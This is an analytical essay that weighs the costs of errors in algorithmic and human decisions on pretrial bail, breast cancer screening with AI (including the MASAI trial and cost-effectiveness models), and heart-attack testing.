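A simple loss ratio counts bail as a success when the judge imposes it on a dangerous defendant, even if the defendant commits a crime anyway and bail prevents nothing. It also counts a backlash case as an ordinary false positive, although bail caused a new crime, perhaps because the defendant lost a job while in jail.

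The threshold rule changes when the judge considers both outcomes. If bail has the same cost for everyone and a new crime is equally bad whenever it happens, the judge should impose bail when it reduces the risk of a new crime by more than the cost of bail divided by the cost of a crime. Suppose that quotient is 0.1, and bail would reduce one defendant's risk from 40% to 35% and another's from 25% to 5%. The judge should impose bail only on the second, although any risk score would rank the first higher. An algorithm could therefore predict crime perfectly and still recommend bail for the wrong people.

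Imai and colleagues also allow the cost of a decision to depend directly on the road not taken. Jailing a safe defendant and jailing a preventable one both end without a new arrest, but a judge may regard the first as worse because it was unnecessary. They call this regret. Their model has three quantities, all relative to the cost of a new crime after release. These are the cost of bail (*c*), the cost of a new crime under bail (*k*) and the regret at imposing bail on someone who would have been fine without it (*g*). It also includes a smaller regret, *g* × *k*, for releasing someone who would not have been arrested under bail. With *p* as the risk after release and *q* as the risk under bail, their costs imply that bail is worthwhile when

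*p* − (*k* × *q*) > (*c* + *g* × (1 − *k*)) / (1 + *g*)

Here is what the rule recommends for an invented defendant whose risk is 40% after release and 25% under bail, when *c* is 0.2:

| Cost of a crime under bail (*k*) | Regret (*g*) | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Bail |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Release |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Release |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Bail |

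Regret changes the decision from bail to release in the first pair and from release to bail in the second. The reversal comes from the smaller regret, which penalises the release of anyone who would have stayed out of trouble under bail, including safe defendants. This penalty is odd, and a reader who rejects it would get different answers.

The Utah data cover 9,855 first arrests, which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When judges didn't see the PSA, they set bail in 52.7% of all cases even though it would have recommended release, and they released someone it would not have recommended releasing in only 5.0%. Judges released about 24% of defendants without bail when they saw the score, compared with 18% when they didn't. In Wisconsin, the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. PSA scores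 are the same everywhere, but the formulas that turn them into recommendations are local, as are judges' habits, so neither state's result shows whether algorithms in general are harsher than judges.

The main comparison is between judges with the score and judges without it. As the assumed cost of cash bail rises, judges with the score do better over a wider range of the other values, as expected, since seeing the score made them more lenient. Adding some regret widens the range further, but the effect weakens at higher levels. Raising the cost of a crime under bail also generally favours judges with the score, though for violent crime without regret it does the opposite. The ranking therefore depends on values that nobody has measured. Imai and colleagues chose illustrative values and say that real use would require careful work to learn what decision-makers value.

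Some of the findings also require stronger assumptions about the data than others. When there are only two options, random assignment is enough to compare judges with and without the score. To evaluate the score on its own, or an ideal rule, the researchers must know everything relevant that the judges knew. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers obtained the files the judges saw, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. They used a language model to turn these accounts into data, so the result depends on whether the model captured whatever influenced the judge.

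Some scholars doubt that regret belongs in such calculations. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that preferences that include regret can be coherent, and that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that the dispute matters less when there are only two options, because any costs of the additive kind used in Utah can then be replaced with ordinary costs that rank all decision rules identically. With three or more options, such as release, low bail and high bail, there may be no equivalent ordinary costs.

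However, a welfare estimate needs more than coherence. A safe defendant and a preventable one who spend the same week in jail lose the same wages and time with their families. Regret adds a judgement that the first was wronged. That may be a good reason to release him, but it isn't an additional harm measurable in days or dollars. An analyst who includes it in a total should also report it separately.

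## Crimes, detention days and lost earnings in pretrial decisions

The 24.7% fall in "crime" in the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues is a fall in missed court dates. Valuing it at the cost of burglaries and assaults would give a far larger welfare gain than the study supports.

Even missed court dates vary in seriousness. The records count both defendants who flee the state and defendants who forget the date as failures to appear. The public seems to care about the difference. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Favor Expanded Pretrial Release, Limited Use of Jail* (2018), survey participants had serious concerns that released defendants would flee prosecution or commit violence, but worried less about missed court dates.

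Kleinberg and colleagues also trained algorithms to predict new arrests. The table shows their results converted to people per 10,000 defendants, with the release rate held at the judges' level.

| Who decides | Miss a court date | Arrested for any new crime | Arrested for a violent crime | Arrested for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,134 | 1,908 | 276 | 139 |
| Algorithm that predicts missed court dates | 854 | 1,697 | 235 | 121 |
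| Algorithm that predicts any new arrest | 965 | 1,571 | 191 | 82 |
| Algorithm that predicts arrest for murder, rape or robbery | 1,096 | 1,747 | 158 | 59 |

All three algorithms do better than the judges in every column, but the gains differ widely. The first prevents 280 missed court dates and 18 arrests for murder, rape or robbery, while the last prevents 38 missed court dates and 80 of those arrests. A court can use only one ranking at a time, so an analyst can't combine the 280 from one row with the 80 from another.

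If a court jails one member of a group of robbers, the others may carry on without him, or someone else may take his place. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such replacement would make their estimated reductions in new arrests too large. This problem doesn't apply to missed court dates.

### From fewer detentions to fewer days

The study's other main result is a 41.8% cut in the number of people jailed, with no increase in missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an average stay of about two months for New York City. If a court detains 2,000 people a year for 60 days each, the algorithm would free 836 of them and avoid about 50,000 days of detention a year.

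This assumes that the people the algorithm frees would otherwise have stayed as long as the average detainee. That could be badly wrong, because jail stays vary widely and the algorithm frees the safest detainees, who may well face lesser charges and have shorter cases. Suppose eight of ten detainees leave after 5 days and the other two stay for 280, so the average stay is 60 days. Freeing the eight would save 40 days in total, but an estimate based on the average would be 480.

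In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, a talk to a conference of American judges, Yang (2018) used a much lower figure. She calculated that detention adds 14.4 days in jail for a marginal defendant, one whom some judges would detain and others would release. Her figure comes from work on other cities, so it may not fit New York, but it shows how much the choice of figure matters.

| Assumption | People freed | Days each | Days saved |
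|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, average stay | 836 | 60 | 50,160 |
| Most pessimistic version of the New York simulation (18.5% fewer jailed), average stay | 370 | 60 | 22,200 |
| Main result, marginal stay | 836 | 14.4 | 12,038 |
| Most pessimistic version, marginal stay | 370 | 14.4 | 5,328 |

People who post bail introduce an error in the other direction. Kleinberg and colleagues count defendants as released if they got out at any time before their case ended, so the 50,000 days exclude, for example, a week someone spent in jail while relatives raised the money. Even small bail amounts can cause such delays. Dobbie and Yang (2021) report in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* that many New York defendants in 2013 stayed in jail because they could not or would not post bail of $500 or less. Releasing people immediately would also save the days spent waiting to post bail, but the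 simulation doesn't estimate their number.

Pretrial release may also reduce total jail time by less than the number of detention days it avoids, because courts usually deduct time already served from a jail sentence. A released defendant who later receives a jail sentence may serve those days after trial instead.

The study's data cover 2008–2013, and in January 2020 New York abolished cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, although later amendments gave judges back some discretion. Drug charges accounted for 32% of the detained defendants in the data. Many people facing such charges would now be released without any algorithm, so applying the 41.8% figure to today's caseload would count releases that already happen under the new law.

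### What detention does to defendants

Counting detention days leaves out harm that continues after release. Defendants who are detained have worse prospects than those who are released, but they also had worse prospects before their arrest, so comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate the effect of detention. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient bail judges. They linked federal tax records to court records for over 300,000 defendants arrested in Miami and Philadelphia between 2007 and 2014.

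Suppose two judges see similar defendants. The strict judge detains 50% of them and the lenient judge 40%, and three years later the employment rate is 1 percentage point lower among the strict judge's defendants. The extra 10 percentage points in detention must account for the whole difference, so one in ten of the additional detainees lacks a job because of detention. This reasoning works only if the judge affects employment through detention alone. It also applies only to the marginal defendants, about 13% of the total, and provides little information about people whom every judge would release or every judge would detain.

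Dobbie and colleagues found that detention makes a conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. They found no net effect on later crime, but detention could still prevent crimes while the person is inside and lead to as many afterwards.

Their estimates for work and income cover the third and fourth years after arrest, according to Dobbie and Yang. The earned income tax credit (EITC) is a federal payment to low-paid workers.

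| Outcome | Average for detained defendants | Effect of detention | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has any formal earnings | 37.8% | −9.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Receives the EITC | 23.3% | −10.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Formal earnings per year | $5,887 | −$948 | $1,128 |
| Unemployment benefits per year | $245 | −$293 | $193 |
| EITC payments per year | $357 | −$209 | $127 |

The three losses total $1,450 a year. Dobbie and Yang assume that the percentage loss lasts for the rest of a working life and discount future years at 3%, which gives a lifetime loss of about $29,000. Nearly $19,000 of this is lost earnings.

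The evidence that detention reduces formal work is much stronger than the evidence for the $29,000 figure. The estimated loss of earnings is smaller than its standard error, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about $3,200 a year to a gain of about $1,300, or from a loss of $63,000 to a gain of $25,000 over a lifetime. The projection also extends an effect from two years of data over several decades. Tax records miss cash jobs, so a defendant who moves from a payroll job to informal work appears to have lost all his wages.

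On the other hand, the $29,000 leaves out harm to anyone else, and more than half of pretrial detainees have children under 18. Dobbie and Yang looked for wider effects by comparing 24 counties over the 2000s. A 10-point rise in the detention rate was associated with a 1.4-point rise in the poverty rate. They warn against treating this as causal, because counties where detention rose may have been getting poorer for other reasons.

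In *Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms*, a research roundup for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) claims that jail worsens both crime and court attendance from the first day. The attendance claim conflicts with the results from Miami and Philadelphia, where detention reduced missed court dates by 15.6 percentage points.

### The partial cost-benefit calculation

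Yang combined these effects into a cost for detaining one marginal defendant:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of freedom | $158 | $2,015 |
| Lost lifetime earnings | $18,960 | $18,960 |
| Lost benefits and tax credits | $10,041 | $10,041 |
| Cost of running the jail ($20 a day for 14.4 days) | $288 | $288 |
| Net increase in future crime | $26,123 | $70,104 |
| Fewer missed court dates (15.6% of $1,185) | −$185 | −$185 |
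| Net cost of detention | $55,385 | $101,223 |

Time in jail, including the cost of running the jail, makes up less than 3% of either total. Most of the rest comes from the estimates that are hardest to trust. Future crime is the largest item, even though Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect on it. Both results can be right if detention leads to costlier crimes but not more of them. But the large figure could also come from multiplying small, statistically uncertain changes by very high prices per crime.

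The $10,041 in lost benefits is a loss to the defendant but mostly a saving for taxpayers, so an estimate of the cost to society should exclude most of it. Without future crime and lost benefits, the total falls to between $19,000 and $21,000. About nine-tenths of that is estimated lost earnings, and the true loss could be zero.

The calculation is more convincing for missed court dates. At $1,185 each, preventing them is worth only $185 per detention, and even a price ten times higher would make it $1,850. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, similarly conclude that detention prevents too few missed court dates to justify the economic harm to defendants. The main New York results count only missed court dates, and preventing 280 of them among 10,000 defendants would be worth about $332,000 at Yang's price, or $33 per defendant.

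### What a crime costs

Researchers price crimes in three main ways. The simplest is to add up direct costs, such as medical bills, stolen property, lost wages, and spending on police and prisons. This leaves out fear and pain, so some researchers add what juries award for pain and suffering in lawsuits over similar injuries. Others ask households how much they would pay for less crime. If 100 million households would each pay $100 a year for a programme that prevents 400,000 burglaries a year, they value preventing each burglary at $25,000.

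Mark Cohen and colleagues (2004) used the survey approach in *Willingness-to-Pay for Crime Control Programs*. Kathryn McCollister and colleagues (2010) combined direct costs with jury awards in *The Cost of Crime to Society*.

| Crime | Cohen and colleagues (2000 dollars) | McCollister and colleagues (2008 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | $25,000 | $6,462 |
| Robbery | $232,000 (armed robbery only) | $42,310 |
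| Serious assault | $70,000 | $107,020 |
| Rape and sexual assault | $237,000 | $240,776 |
| Murder | $9.7 million | $8.98 million |

After adjusting for the rise in prices of about a quarter between 2000 and 2008, the survey price is nearly five times as high for burglary and almost seven times as high for robbery, although the narrower definition explains part of the robbery gap. The lists are much closer for rape and murder. The order of severity also differs, since a robbery costs over three times as much as an assault in the first list and less than half as much in the second.

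Differences in cost can be even larger within a broad category of crime. The New York algorithm that predicts murder, rape and robbery prevents 80 arrests for those crimes per 10,000 defendants. If all 80 were for robbery, preventing them would be worth $3.4 million at McCollister and colleagues' prices. If one were for murder instead, the total would be $12.3 million.

### What a day in jail costs

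Yang's range for the loss of freedom comes to $11 to $140 a day. The low end matches an estimate by David Abrams and Chris Rohlfs (2011), who used the Philadelphia bail experiment to infer that defendants would pay roughly $1,000 to stay out of jail for 90 days. But the detained defendants in Miami and Philadelphia had an average income of $4,524 in the year before their arrest, so a low estimate may reflect their poverty more than how little they mind jail.

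Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, compared the harms of detention and crime directly, without converting them to money. They asked people to imagine being both a detainee and a crime victim, and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

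Combining these answers with the price lists gives a price for a day in jail:

| Equivalent harm | Price of a day, McCollister and colleagues | Price of a day, Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One day = a burglary | $6,462 | $25,000 |
| Three days = a robbery | $14,103 | $77,333 |
| 30 days = a serious assault | $3,567 | $2,333 |

These prices are too high in one respect, because both lists include some costs to people other than the victim, while the respondents compared only what they would suffer. But even a tenth of the lowest figure is $233, well above Yang's highest price. The price per day is lowest for the month-long stay, perhaps because the first days in jail are the most frightening or because people find long stays hard to imagine.

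Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. They cite a study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent arrest, while the median survey respondent would accept jailing only one.

The New York data suggest that a better algorithm would narrow this gap. Among the riskiest 1% of released defendants, as ranked by an algorithm trained on violent crime, 22% were arrested for a violent crime before their case ended. Preventing one such arrest would mean jailing four or five of these defendants. At two months each, that is about nine months in jail, far less than 40 months but still more than the median respondent would accept. Many violent crimes don't lead to an arrest, so the true number of months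 in jail per crime prevented is probably lower than both figures.

The survey is a limited guide to bail policy. The answers are hypothetical, and Stevenson and Mayson give a detainee's suffering the same weight as a victim's. They argue that the presumption of innocence requires this, but acknowledge a strong intuition that the suffering of someone credibly accused of threatening another person should count for less. They also leave out flight risk, so their results can't be used to estimate how many days in jail are worth one missed court date.

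### How the price of a day can reverse the choice

Suppose the court with 2,000 detainees can use an algorithm in one of two ways. It can detain the same number of people but choose them better, which prevents 40 robberies. Or it can spare 836 people 60 days in jail each, with no change in robberies. The table values each robbery at $42,310, McCollister and colleagues' estimate, and each day in jail at the two ends of Yang's range. It omits all other effects.

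| Price of a day in jail | Value of 50,160 fewer days in jail | Value of 40 fewer robberies | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $0.55 million | $1.69 million | Prevent robberies |
| $140 | $7.02 million | $1.69 million | Free people |

The two policies are equally good if a day in jail is priced at about $34. With stays of 14.4 days, this break-even price rises to about $141, so the policies are almost exactly tied even at Yang's highest price. With 60-day stays and Cohen and colleagues' price for armed robbery, preventing robberies is better at both prices for a day in jail. Under the survey answers, reducing detention is much better. If three days in jail are as bad as one robbery, 50,160 days are as bad as 16,720 robberies.

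The cost of running the jail can also change the result. Yang's estimate of $20 a day is low because releasing one person barely changes what the jail spends on guards and buildings. Adding it to the $11 for lost freedom gives $31, just below the break-even price. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a cost of about $30,000 a year, or $82 a day, which is closer to what a city might save by closing a whole jail. At that figure, releasing people is better even if their freedom is valued at only $11 a day.

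At $18,960 each, the 836 people would gain about $15.9 million in earnings from release, more than the cost of the 40 robberies on either price list, whatever the price of a day in jail. But the $18,960 is an estimate from Miami and Philadelphia, applied here to a different group of defendants, and its margin of error includes zero.

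## Missed cancers and unneeded tests in medicine

The number of missed cancers depends on how the term is defined. A missed cancer can be a tumour visible on a mammogram that the radiologist did not report, an interval cancer (one found between two screenings), or a cancer that later kills the patient. Screening programmes usually track interval cancers because cancer registries record them, so no one has to reread old images.

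Interval cancers and reading errors overlap only partly. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some of these grew so fast that they did not exist at the time of the screening, others existed but did not show up on the mammogram, and the rest are reading errors. A radiologist may also overlook a slow tumour that is then found at the next screening two years later, which is a reading error but does not lead to an interval cancer.

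Researchers review earlier images to separate errors from bad luck. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two experienced radiologists review the previous mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, images with minimal signs, and false negatives. Such reviews probably overstate errors, because reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer will look harder at faint signs than someone reading hundreds of mostly healthy scans.

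### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, either because it grows too slowly or because the patient would have died of something else first. It differs from a false positive because the cancer is real. It counts as a success in an accuracy table, although the patient gains nothing from the detection and may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry.

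Nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and so don't see what it would have done untreated. This is another case of the selective labels problem. Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. If screening finds more cancers in one of two similar groups, but the same number appear in both groups later, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

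Detecting more cancers can also fail to prevent deaths even when the cancers are dangerous. Suppose that without screening, a woman would have noticed a lump at 62 and died at 68. If screening finds the tumour at 60 but it has already spread, she may still die at 68. In that case, she survives eight years after diagnosis instead of six, but only because she was diagnosed two years earlier.

An extra 100 detections might consist of 15 cancers that would have appeared before the next screening, 60 that the next screening would have found, and 25 that would never have harmed the patient. Patients in the first group probably benefit most, those in the second benefit from being diagnosed a year or two earlier, and those in the third are harmed. Multiplying all 100 detections by the value of preventing a breast cancer death would greatly overstate the benefit.

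### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram.

In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For examinations that scored 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after finishing their own reading.

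The detection and workload results are from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The interval cancer results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The table converts both sets of results to rates per 100,000 women.

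| Per 100,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 | About 140 more (29%) |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 | 21 fewer (12%) |
| False positives | 1,455 | 1,447 | 8 more |
| Readings by radiologists | 115,000 | 207,000 | 92,000 fewer (44%) |

The estimate of 21 fewer interval cancers is very uncertain. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range corresponds to between about 62 fewer and about 32 more interval cancers than the control group's 176.

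MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the AI procedure was at least acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or 35 more per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI with fewer readings is not much worse, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

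The rise in detections is much more certain, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%, but it may be unusually large. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found almost the same detection rate with AI as with two radiologists, and MASAI was the clear outlier among the studies that used AI for triage. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women did find more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without, but the study was not randomised.

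### What the extra cancers were

The AI procedure found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women with practically no more false positives, so it would be better at any loss ratio if every cancer found were a benefit. But it prevented perhaps only 21 interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups the same number of tumours, which leaves about 120 extra detections to explain. Some may be due to chance. The rest are cancers that would have surfaced at the next screening, later, or never.

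The reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, doesn't show whether the additional cancers found were harmful. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, while the control group had 262 and 93. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and that part would remain even if all the additional cancers were harmless.

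The types of cancer are more informative. In situ cancers have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some never would. Among invasive cancers, the subtype called luminal A has the best outlook. The table gives the actual numbers of women, and some of the numbers for interval cancers were calculated by subtraction.

| Type of cancer | Found at screening: AI / no AI | Interval cancers: AI / no AI |
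|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 |
| Invasive, other subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 |

Interval cancers fell only in the bottom row, among the more dangerous subtypes. There, AI's 21 additional detections came with 16 fewer interval cancers, as one would expect if it found tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. In the other two rows, 55 more detections came with slightly more interval cancers. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* cites this pattern as a reason to worry about overdiagnosis.

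Some evidence also counts against that worry. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 of the 21 extra in situ cancers were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the additional cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, and the largest increase by grade was in the least aggressive invasive cancers, from 67 to 100.

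The next screening round could distinguish between the two explanations. If AI found slow-growing cancers earlier, the AI group should have correspondingly fewer cancers to find next time. If the AI group's total is still higher after several years, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation. Comparing deaths would take even longer and require far more women, because most women with small screen-detected tumours survive.

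### The price of a second reader

Radiologists made every final decision in both groups. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and the radiologists often disagreed with the system. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If the hospitals had recalled everyone with a score of 10, they would have recalled 3,800 women rather than 1,110.

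MASAI's procedure would therefore seem to comply with AB 1979, California's law against AI replacing medical judgment, and repealing such a law would not produce MASAI's gains. The trial instead measures the losses from requiring two radiologists rather than one for low-risk scans. It removed most second readings and also gave the remaining reader AI advice, so it cannot show how much of the rise in detection came from the advice.

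The net saving is small, at about 60 cents per woman. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, use costs from Linköping University Hospital, where a reading costs €2.70 and the AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. At those prices, 92,000 fewer readings save about €248,000 per 100,000 women, but the licence costs €190,000. The 3,200 hours of radiologists' time saved may matter more in countries that cannot hire enough radiologists.

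### Reading without a radiologist

To estimate the welfare cost of a human-authority mandate in screening, a study would have to let the AI make some decisions that the mandate reserves for a radiologist. The older Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes close. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same women, and the AI alone did about as well as the two radiologists, as AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reported. But the AI was alone only as the first reader, because two radiologists met to decide whether to recall each woman whose examination it flagged.

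In a Spanish study from March 2026, AI cleared about two-thirds of mammograms as low-risk without a radiologist reading them. Detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists still read the remaining third, so the AI could clear women but not recall them. A mandate for human review is most likely to be worth relaxing for decisions to clear women, since radiologists spend most of their time on healthy women.

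Cancers that the AI misses are hard to count because the women it clears do not have biopsies. If no radiologist reads the mammogram, a missed cancer stays unknown until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it, so it is not included in figures on detection and recall. Researchers have to follow the cleared women until their next screening and compare their interval cancers with those of similar women whose scans a radiologist read.

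Studies of old mammograms can use years of existing follow-up data. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a study from Norway, compared two versions of an AI model and counted both screen-detected and interval cancers as cancers the model should flag.

| Share of cancers given the highest AI score | Older version | Newer version |
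|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The newer version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at flagging the ones that screening had missed. Researchers who verified cancers only through radiologists' recalls would have seen the improvement but not that it didn't extend to missed cancers.

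Even this method treats the AI and the radiologists differently. If radiologists recalled a woman whom the AI would have cleared, her biopsy shows who was right, but if the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists cleared, her cancer counts only if it appeared during follow-up. A slow tumour that the AI spotted may therefore count as a false alarm, which makes the AI look worse than it is. If researchers assume that every woman with a low AI score was healthy, the AI looks better than it is.

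*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to replace radiologists with AI "has not been produced". The average AUC for AI alone was about 0.89, but the prediction interval for a new setting runs from 0.73 to 0.96, so AI could be a much worse reader in one programme than in another. The Spanish results are more recent than the studies the review covers, and they weaken its conclusion for low-risk scans but not for recall decisions.

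### From cancers to life-years and money

Economists convert cancers into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year with serious illness counts for less than one. Lyth and colleagues simulated 1,000 Swedish women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, with and without AI. In their main version, one radiologist reads low-risk scans and two read the rest, as in MASAI but with a lower threshold for the second reading.

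The model works in several steps:

1. Screening with AI finds cancer in 0.61% of women in each round, compared with 0.51% without it. These figures come from MASAI's early results.
2. The total number of cancers is the same either way, at about 0.72% per round. Whatever screening does not find becomes an interval cancer, so these fall from 0.21% to 0.11%.
3. Interval cancers tend to be more advanced. At ages 55–74, 23% of them are in stage III or IV at diagnosis, compared with 6% of cancers found at screening.
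4. Women with more advanced cancer are more likely to have it spread, to die and to need expensive treatment. Once it has spread to distant organs, 37% die of it within a year.
5. The model adds up each group's QALYs and costs, and discounts future years at 3%.

For every 1,000 women, AI adds 10.8 QALYs, or about four days of full health per woman, and saves €59,320. At the researchers' threshold of €50,000 per QALY, the health gain and savings together are worth about €600 per woman over her lifetime. Nearly all the savings come from treating fewer advanced cancers, because the cost of the AI licence cancels out the savings on radiologists.

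The second step matters most. It assumes that every extra cancer found would otherwise have become an interval cancer before the next screening, so there is no overdiagnosis and interval cancers fall by almost half. MASAI later found a fall of 12%, and even the most favourable end of its confidence interval is 35%. If the health gain shrinks in proportion, it drops from 10.8 QALYs to about 2.8, with a range from a gain of 8 to a loss of 4, and the value per woman falls from €600 to about €155.

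This rescaling is rough. It leaves out the benefit of finding cancers one round early, which would raise the figure, and the harm of overdiagnosis, which would lower it. The third step may also overstate the benefit, because it treats a would-be interval cancer found by AI as no more likely to be advanced than any other screen-detected cancer. Cancers that are about to cause symptoms often grow fast, so finding them a few months earlier may help less than this assumption implies.

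Lyth and colleagues report that AI was both cheaper and better for health in 95.2% of simulations that varied the inputs. Those simulations all assumed that the total number of cancers is fixed, so the 95.2% does not reflect the greatest source of uncertainty.

### Two prices for removing the radiologist

The Swedish model also includes a version in which AI alone reads low-risk scans. The most useful comparison is with a version in which one radiologist reads every scan with AI support.

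| Per 1,000 women, compared with two radiologists and no AI | QALYs gained | Saved on screening |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist with AI reads every scan | 8.8 | €8,439 |
| AI alone reads low-risk scans, one radiologist reads the others | 5.2 | €29,376 |

Removing the radiologist from low-risk scans saves about €21,000 and loses 3.6 QALYs, or one QALY for every €5,800 saved. At €50,000 per QALY, a mandate to keep the radiologist would be well worth its cost. This result follows almost directly from Lyth and colleagues' assumption that the cancer detection rate falls by 9% in the second version and by only 3% in the first.

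Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*. They simulated 10,000 women over 50 years and assumed that 40% attend screening.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (assumed) | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (assumed) | 95.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
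| False negatives | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| False positives | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| QALYs compared with two radiologists | – | 15.9 more | 72.0 more |
| Cost compared with two radiologists | – | S$316,000 less | S$1.35 million more |

Goh and colleagues prefer combining a radiologist with AI because it improves health and saves money. But for every 10,000 women, AI alone gains another 56.1 QALYs for S$1.67 million more. That is about S$29,700 per QALY, below their S$50,000 threshold for good value. If each QALY is valued at S$50,000, requiring a radiologist's involvement would have a net welfare cost of about S$1.14 million per 10,000 women, or S$114 each.

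That figure depends heavily on how the model counts false recalls. It includes the cost of the extra tests and biopsies, but does not appear to deduct any quality of life for the fear that false recalls cause. AI alone produces 2,871 more false recalls than the combination, and it would lose its advantage if each one were as bad as losing three days of full health. Waiting a few weeks to hear whether one has cancer might well be that bad.

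The model also takes AI's sensitivity and specificity from earlier validation studies, which may include more cancers than ordinary screening does, and assumes both figures would be the same in Singapore's programme. For AI used alone, specificity affected the cost per QALY more than any other input did. A programme could raise the AI's threshold to reduce false recalls, but it would then find fewer cancers, and the model tests only one threshold.

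In one model, removing the radiologist harms health and saves money, while in the other it improves health and costs money. The results differ mainly because the models use different assumed error rates for AI without a radiologist.

### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors in emergency departments must first decide whom to test, whereas in mammography everyone invited has the same test and the dispute is about who reads it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied testing decisions for patients who might be having a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict heart attack risk, then looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk or had not tested despite a high one.

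They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test others who were predictably at high risk. If financial incentives or fear of lawsuits were the only cause, we would expect doctors to have tested too many people at every level of risk. Testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones suggests that doctors were ranking patients' risk badly, much as New York's judges seemed to do with defendants.

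Mullainathan and Obermeyer find suggestive evidence that doctors misjudge whom to test because they use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. A patient with an unusual combination of less dramatic warning signs may then go home untested.

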